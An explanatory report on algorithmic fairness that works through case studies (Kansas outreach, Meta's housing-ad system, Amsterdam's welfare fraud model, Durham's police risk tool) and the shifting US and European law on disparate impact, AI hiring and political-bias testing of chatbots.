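| Advice for classroom fundraising appeals likely to fail, United States | 1,000 appeals | Richer and poorer schools |

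The first three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth was an imagined program that used public data. The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of those in need whom the program reaches. Before correction, the Kansas models they would have chosen had 40% to 100% higher recall for white people than for Black people. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group, chosen to equalize recall on past data, and tested the cut-offs on later data. Recall for Black and white people became almost equal. In all four programs, the share of places that went to those in need changed by no more than one percentage point.

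Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps to explain this. When a program can reach only the people at highest risk, those just above and just below the cut-off are nearly all at high risk. Suppose the Kansas program moved 50 of its 500 places from one group to another. If 25 of the 50 people who lost a place would have returned to jail, and 24 of the 50 who gained one would have, the program would reach one fewer person in need, and the share of places going to people in need would fall by 0.2 percentage points. The trade-off might be larger for programs with more places, or with data that predict need much better for one group than for another. The researchers tested only one measure of fairness.

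The program gave up little to make the correction, but some people lost their places, because a program with 500 places can't reach more Black residents without reaching fewer others. Someone who thinks only calibration matters could also object that two people with the same risk score now get different treatment because of their race. The results remove the objection that equal recall wastes public money, but people still have to decide whether they want equal recall.

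### Different corrections change different people's outcomes

Developers who agree on a fairness measure must still choose how to meet it, and that choice affects who gains and loses. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two ways to close a gap between men and women. The first rejects a man who had been accepted, and the second accepts a woman who had been rejected. The two corrected models are equally accurate and equally fair by the chosen measure, but the first accepts a third of applicants and the second two thirds.

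Krco and colleagues applied several debiasing methods to five datasets and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. In each dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose outcome changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them.

That figure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. It counts only people whom all the methods affect, so a single unusual method can lower it sharply. On one credit dataset, for instance, one method changed 0.42% of predictions on average and another changed 18.41%. Even if the second method had changed every prediction the first did, the overlap could not have been much above 2%.

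Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times on the same data. On the US income records, one method changed 18.9% of predictions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs, so whether the correction affected a given person depended almost entirely on chance. Another method, which involves no randomness, changed the same 11.2% of predictions every time.

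A man who loses a loan because of such a correction can fairly ask why he lost it rather than someone with a similar file. But the original model's decisions may be no easier to justify. When the invented bank gives its last ten loans to ten of 20 equally risky applicants, the other ten can ask the same question. This arbitrariness is therefore a reason to choose carefully among corrections, but a poor reason to keep the original model. Krco and colleagues propose that developers report how many people a correction affects, who they are, whether it helps or hurts them, how it changes the overall acceptance rate, and whom it leaves out.

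### Levelling down

Some corrections close a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone, which is called leveling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common debiasing methods routinely level down.

They imagine a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the tool flags 80 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients. A hospital could close the gap in two ways.

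- It could stop flagging the 18 white patients about whom the tool is least certain, of whom 10 will develop cancer and 8 won't.
- It could flag 50 more Black patients, of whom 10 will develop cancer and 40 won't.

| | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | |
| Flag fewer white patients | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 2 more |
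| Flag more Black patients | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 30 more |

The first option makes white patients as a group worse off, with ten more missed cancers and eight fewer needless scans, and it does nothing for any Black patient. Yet a program that looks for the most accurate way to equalize recall will select it, because a missed cancer and a needless scan each count as one error, so this option adds only 2 errors instead of 30. Many programs will mix the two options, raising recall for one group and lowering it for the other, because changing the least certain cases in each group adds the fewest errors.

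Mittelstadt and colleagues found this mixed pattern when they ran standard examples from the popular fairness toolkits Microsoft Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision lowered average recall for every group. Developers can easily miss such losses if they report only the size of the gap between groups.

A loss to the better-off group isn't always levelling down in this sense. In the Kansas program, white residents lost places that other people received. The cancer tool doesn't allocate a fixed number of places, so missing cancers in white patients frees up nothing for Black patients.

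Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for each group instead of requiring equality. If the hospital required the tool to find at least 80% of cancers in every group, only the second option would qualify. People would still disagree about where to set the minimum and how many needless scans it is worth. But almost everyone could reject the first option, except people who value equality enough to accept worse predictions for it, as some participants in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments did.

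### Facebook's housing ads

In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a US Justice Department case over discrimination in housing ads. Earlier research had found that Facebook's software could show an ad mostly to one race or sex even when the advertiser hadn't chosen that. Meta agreed to compare the people who saw each housing ad with the people who could have seen it. If an ad's eligible audience was half men and half women, but 40% of its views went to men and 60% to women, the "variance" was 10%. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep variance to 10% or less by race for 81% of ads and by sex for 91.7%.

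Meta's solution, the Variance Reduction System, measured the variance while an ad was running and raised or lowered the advertiser's bids to reach more of the group that was seeing it too little. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested it by running pairs of identical ads, only one of which they labeled as a housing ad to switch the system on. Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18. (This comparison favors Meta a little, because the researchers couldn't see the eligible audience and estimated it from the ads that ran with the system on.)

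The correction met its target, but each ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. One ad was for a hair product, and the software would otherwise have shown it mainly to Black women. Four of six comparisons for this ad showed levelling down, meaning that the system reduced the number of people who saw it in both of the groups compared.

The settlement allowed this because it counted views rather than people. An ad that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would have had no variance by sex. It also counted every ad equally, whatever its size. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could exempt 79% of all views by leaving out the largest 19% of ads. They don't claim that Meta did this.

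The researchers then tried a simpler approach, splitting each $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The researchers don't present it as a finished solution, since equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure, but the results show that much of the loss was avoidable.

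Meta and the government agreed on a numerical target without having to agree on a theory of fairness in advertising. The main faults that Imana and colleagues found were technical, in how the settlement measured exposure and how Meta met the target. Someone who thinks advertisers should be free to reach whoever is most likely to respond would object to the target itself, but would still have no reason to prefer a system that reaches fewer people at a higher price.

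### A police risk tool in Durham

Values mattered more in the design of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used to predict whether people they had arrested would reoffend within two years. A moderate-risk rating could make someone eligible for a rehabilitation program instead of prosecution. Marion Oswald and colleagues reported in 2018 that the developers deliberately made the tool cautious, treating a low-risk rating for a dangerous person as a worse mistake than a high-risk rating for a harmless one. Many people would agree, but someone wrongly excluded from the program might not, and data can't show how many harmless people it is acceptable to rate as high risk to avoid rating one dangerous person as low risk.

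The tool also used postcodes, which critics feared would count against people from poor neighborhoods that the police already watched closely. The force planned to drop one of its two postcode predictors. Testing could show how much accuracy the tool would lose, so this disagreement was partly technical. But dropping a predictor would not change the developers' decision about which mistakes were worse.

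### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam made a much more thorough attempt to correct an algorithm. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes it, drawing on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, a job that caseworkers did by hand. Investigators could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes unannounced, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. Officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud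 and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

Amsterdam had to decide what would count as fair in its welfare fraud model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model on four measures.

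| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

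The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

This measure can hide a difference that many people would consider unfair. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

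The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, which persuaded officials to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. The city continued the project even after the council called for an end to it in March 2022. The council said the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

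Tests on earlier applications showed that the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. A developer can weight each of the 40 cases by 1.25 and each of the 60 by about 0.83, so that both groups count as having 50 problem cases, and adjust the cases without problems in the opposite direction. The model is then less likely to associate problems with traits that are common among non-Western applicants.

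This worked on the test data. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But two gaps that the city hadn't tried to correct grew, one in false discovery rates and the other in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children.

In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The model led to more investigations than the caseworkers' process and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

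Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversal is harder to explain, though part of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

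The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives September 2023 as the end date, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the whole project in fall 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

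The Smart Check pilot failed for technical reasons. It was supposed to reduce investigations and find more errors, and it did neither, which was a reason to stop it even apart from bias. The bias correction may have been fragile because it added no new information. It only changed the weight given to old investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which of those applications had deserved investigation was partly subjective.

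The dispute with the Participation Council was about values, and a successful pilot would not have ended it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also thought it was wrong to judge people's future behavior from data about the past. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied for it.

Stopping the pilot didn't give applicants a fair process either, because it left the decisions to caseworkers who had shown bias in the city's own tests. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by 2025.

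## How law sets a standard while the dispute continues

Amsterdam could drop its welfare algorithm without settling what fairness required, but a judge has to rule on a lawsuit. Antidiscrimination law gives judges a test they can apply while the philosophical dispute over fairness continues. Since April 2025, the US government has been trying to dismantle much of that test.

### Treatment and impact

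US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which 14 state attorneys general issued in September 2026, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages one group without adequate justification.

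The second idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. Congress wrote this doctrine into the statute in 1991.

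In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2026), the legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe separates three causes of algorithmic discrimination. If a developer deliberately writes a discriminatory rule into the code, that is disparate treatment. If a model learns a pattern from skewed records, disparate impact law applies. If nobody tested a design choice for its effects, the best legal theory is a duty to investigate, which courts have barely developed. A company's defense that nobody wrote a discriminatory rule addresses only the first of these.

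The ban on disparate treatment also limits how people may correct a model. The Kansas outreach study set a separate cut-off for each racial group. A US employer can't do that with a hiring test, because the 1991 law forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex.

### The four-fifths rule

Almost any hiring test will produce some gap between groups, so officials need a way to decide which gaps to examine. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, offer a rule of thumb. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

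Suppose screening software passes 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 210 of 500 Black applicants on to an interview. The rates are 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.70, so the software falls short of 0.80. It would have to pass 240 Black applicants, or 48%, to reach that ratio.

The rule can give odd results. If a test passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which satisfies the rule, although members of the second group fail five times as often. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.50, which fails the rule, although the gap is only one percentage point. The ratio also ignores sample size. When an employer picks 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but picking one more woman would raise it to 0.80. With 10,000 applicants in each group and rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio passes at 0.90, yet chance would almost never produce such a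 gap. The Guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance as well as the ratio.

The four-fifths rule is a loose form of demographic parity, but failing it only leads to an inquiry. Someone who agrees with Hedden that fairness doesn't require equal selection rates can still accept that a large gap is a reason to check whether the test measures anything useful.

### The three stages of a claim

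If a disparate impact claim under Title VII reaches trial, it has three stages.

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court said that this contrast wasn't enough without a specific practice that produced it.
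2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", for example with evidence that people who score well on a test also do the job well.
3. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Suppose another version of the screening software predicts job performance equally well, costs the same, and passes 57% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate rises to 0.84. An employer who refuses to switch keeps the larger disparity for no business reason.

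This third stage resembles the pluralist's search for an option that dominates the current one. If we applied the test to loans, the invented bank would have to justify its policy, because its lending rates have a ratio of 0.50. It could do so by showing that its scores predict repayment. The critic would then have to find new information, such as the rent records. If none existed, the bank would win the case, though the critic might still be right about justice.

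Applicants often lose at this last stage. Constangy's *Disparate impact liability* cites *Bomar v. Board of Education*, in which a federal appeals court ruled for the employer partly because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues argue that equally accurate, less discriminatory models almost always exist, but a rejected applicant usually has neither the model nor the data needed to find one.

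### The government's case against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes it. The legal argument came on June 9, 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). This Justice Department office advises the executive branch on the law, and it was answering a question from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Its main argument has four steps:

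1. Nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group.
2. An employer who can be liable for a gap, whatever the intent, will be tempted to close it by making decisions based on race.
3. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to pressure others into doing so.
4. Liability is therefore constitutional only where a gap points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

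The office's best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. On the test for captain, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Firefighters who had earned a promotion lost it because of the racial makeup of the group that passed. Defenders of disparate impact should take that harm seriously.

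The office would keep the three stages but make each one easier for employers.

| Stage | Title VII | The 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant identifies a practice that causes the gap | The applicant needs specific facts about causation from the start of the case |
| Justification | The employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related |
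| Alternative | The applicant identifies an equally effective practice with less impact | The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The alternative stage applies to practices that an employer has already justified. But the office also says that only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability, and under that rule the alternative stage would have little effect.

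The opinion also puts employers who want to correct a model in a difficult position. The office says that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap can support an inference of discrimination. An employer comparing two equally accurate models therefore risks a charge of discrimination whether it picks the one with the smaller gap or ignores the gap.

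Civil rights lawyers reject the premise that disparate impact amounts to a quota. The attorneys general define disparate impact as unjustified harm, which can persist "even when more inclusive or less harmful options are available". On this account, an employer with a valid test and no better alternative would not be liable. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarizes a reply by the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, who say the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. NWLC's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) accuses the office of conflating disparate impact with affirmative action, though different legal rules govern the two.

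These replies are persuasive about what the law requires, but less so about how employers behave. A cautious employer may adjust its results to avoid a lawsuit it would probably have won, as New Haven did. Clearer rules on what counts as a valid test would reduce that temptation without requiring proof of likely intent.

Both sides say that statistics can "smoke out" hidden discrimination, but they disagree about whether an unnecessary disparity is wrong when nobody intended it. That question matters more for algorithms than for most employment practices, since a model can learn a disparity that no one wanted or noticed. The developers of the hospital algorithm were trying to predict spending accurately, and they would probably have passed a test of intent.

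### What federal officials can withdraw

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* says that disparate impact claims will remain available unless Congress amends Title VII or the Supreme Court overrules its earlier decisions.

Enforcement is easier to withdraw. According to Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*, an internal memo showed that the EEOC planned to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025, leaving workers to sue on their own. The National Law Review found that the agency has taken down its guidance on AI and algorithmic fairness. The agency has also submitted for White House review a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The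 retreat isn't entirely consistent, since another federal office renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, two weeks after the opinion declared the Guidelines unlawful (DirectEmployers, 2026).

The government may also stop collecting some of the data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' race and sex each year. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may promote stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate. Civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. Without the reports, officials will find it harder to tell which employers to investigate, whatever theory of discrimination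 they hold.

By contrast, four states recently wrote disparate impact liability, the Uniform Guidelines or both into their own law, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. New Jersey finalized disparate impact rules in December 2025, and Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes the Lead on AI Accountability in the Workplace* notes that the state's guidance holds employers responsible even for tools someone else built.

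### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US test of these rules for hiring software is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, who says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, sued the company in 2023. The court refused to dismiss his disparate impact claims, and in May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination. In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

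On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective.

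Workday's objection to combining employers has some merit, because combined figures can show a disparity that exists at no single employer. Suppose one employer interviews 50% of all applicants and another interviews 10%, and neither treats older people differently. If 100 older people apply to the first and 900 to the second, 140 of them get interviews. If the numbers are reversed for younger people, 460 of them do. The combined ratio of older to younger people's interview rates is 0.30, although the ratio at each employer is 1. But if one feature lowered older applicants' scores everywhere, many employers would have too few applicants to detect it, and only a combined analysis would reveal it. Comparing applicants within each employer and then combining the results would address both problems, but it requires data that Workday and its customers hold.

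The federal opinion has little bearing on the age claim. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age discrimination from it because the Constitution doesn't treat age like race.

### Colorado and the charge of ideology

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law requiring companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, before it took effect. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, xAI argued that requiring systems to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech and embeds the state's ideological preferences in private software. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side. On April 24, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general asked the court to suspend the case.

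The complaint has some merit, because the law exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That exemption is itself a position in the dispute over affirmative algorithms. The argument about speech is weaker for a credit score than for a chatbot's essay, since a bank uses the score to make a decision about a person.

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets standards for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main evidence is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to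 obtain documentation from vendors and give users a way to report bad outputs.

The government is right about historical pictures, and disclosure is a sensible remedy where values can't be avoided. But the order also objects to models incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and whether these exist is partly a factual question. A truthful answer to a question about hiring would have to mention evidence such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Training a model to avoid the subject would make it less truthful and no more neutral. Philosophy News' *Valuation Pipelines in AI* similarly notes that an earlier Trump order called for AI free from ideological bias just before stating which goals AI should promote.

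### How companies test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased with different political slants, and had a model grade the answers for five faults:

- giving a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- amplifying the user's charged language
- covering only one side
- dismissing the user's view
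- refusing without good reason

It reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models.

Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and another for an essay opposing it. Claude graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Newer models have replaced all of these models, but the methods still show what each company was trying to achieve.

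Both tests contain value choices. The designers chose topics mainly from US politics, so a view that both American parties take for granted is unlikely to count as bias. They also treat the two sides in each pair of requests as deserving equally good answers. That is reasonable for tax rates, but if one side denies that human activity warms the climate, an equally convincing essay for each side may mislead readers. This conflict between equal treatment and accuracy resembles the one between demographic parity and calibration, with opinions in place of groups. Anthropic acknowledged that people have no agreed definition of political bias, but its test can still expose faults that nearly everyone would want corrected, such as writing three careful paragraphs for one party and refusing to write any for the other.

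### Data duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act also leaves the choice of fairness measure open. It classes systems for uses such as hiring and credit as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. US officials who want to end workforce reports worry that collecting such data encourages discrimination, whereas the EU accepts a limited risk of misuse so that developers can find bias.

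These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. So a rule can be delayed even when nobody has rejected the values behind it.

A duty on developers also doesn't necessarily help the person a system has already harmed. Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act, which lets people claim compensation for discrimination. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticize the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its facial recognition software failed to recognize him. The existing law already covers neutral practices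 that put a group at a particular disadvantage, so the driver may have a claim. But he would have trouble showing that the software fails more often for Black drivers, because he doesn't have the company's error rates.

### How durable is a legal standard?

The American test guided employers for decades while philosophers disagreed about equality. An employer could compute a ratio, check whether its selection test predicted performance and look for a better one, without a theory of justice. But officials could weaken the American test without winning the philosophical argument or getting a vote in Congress. They could stop investigating, delete guidance and propose to collect less data.

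Relying on agreement about results can leave the doctrine vulnerable to attack, because people who accepted it for different reasons may not defend it together. An employer who valued it only for clear rules has less reason to object once the rules change, while someone who thinks unnecessary exclusion is unjust has as much reason as before.

The parts that several institutions support have lasted longer. The 1991 statute, court decisions, state laws and individuals' right to sue don't all depend on whoever runs the EEOC. But they protect people unevenly. If the same screening software gives a ratio of 0.70 everywhere, a New Jersey employer may have to justify it to state officials, while an employer in a state without such a law may face no challenge unless a rejected applicant finds the gap and can afford to sue.
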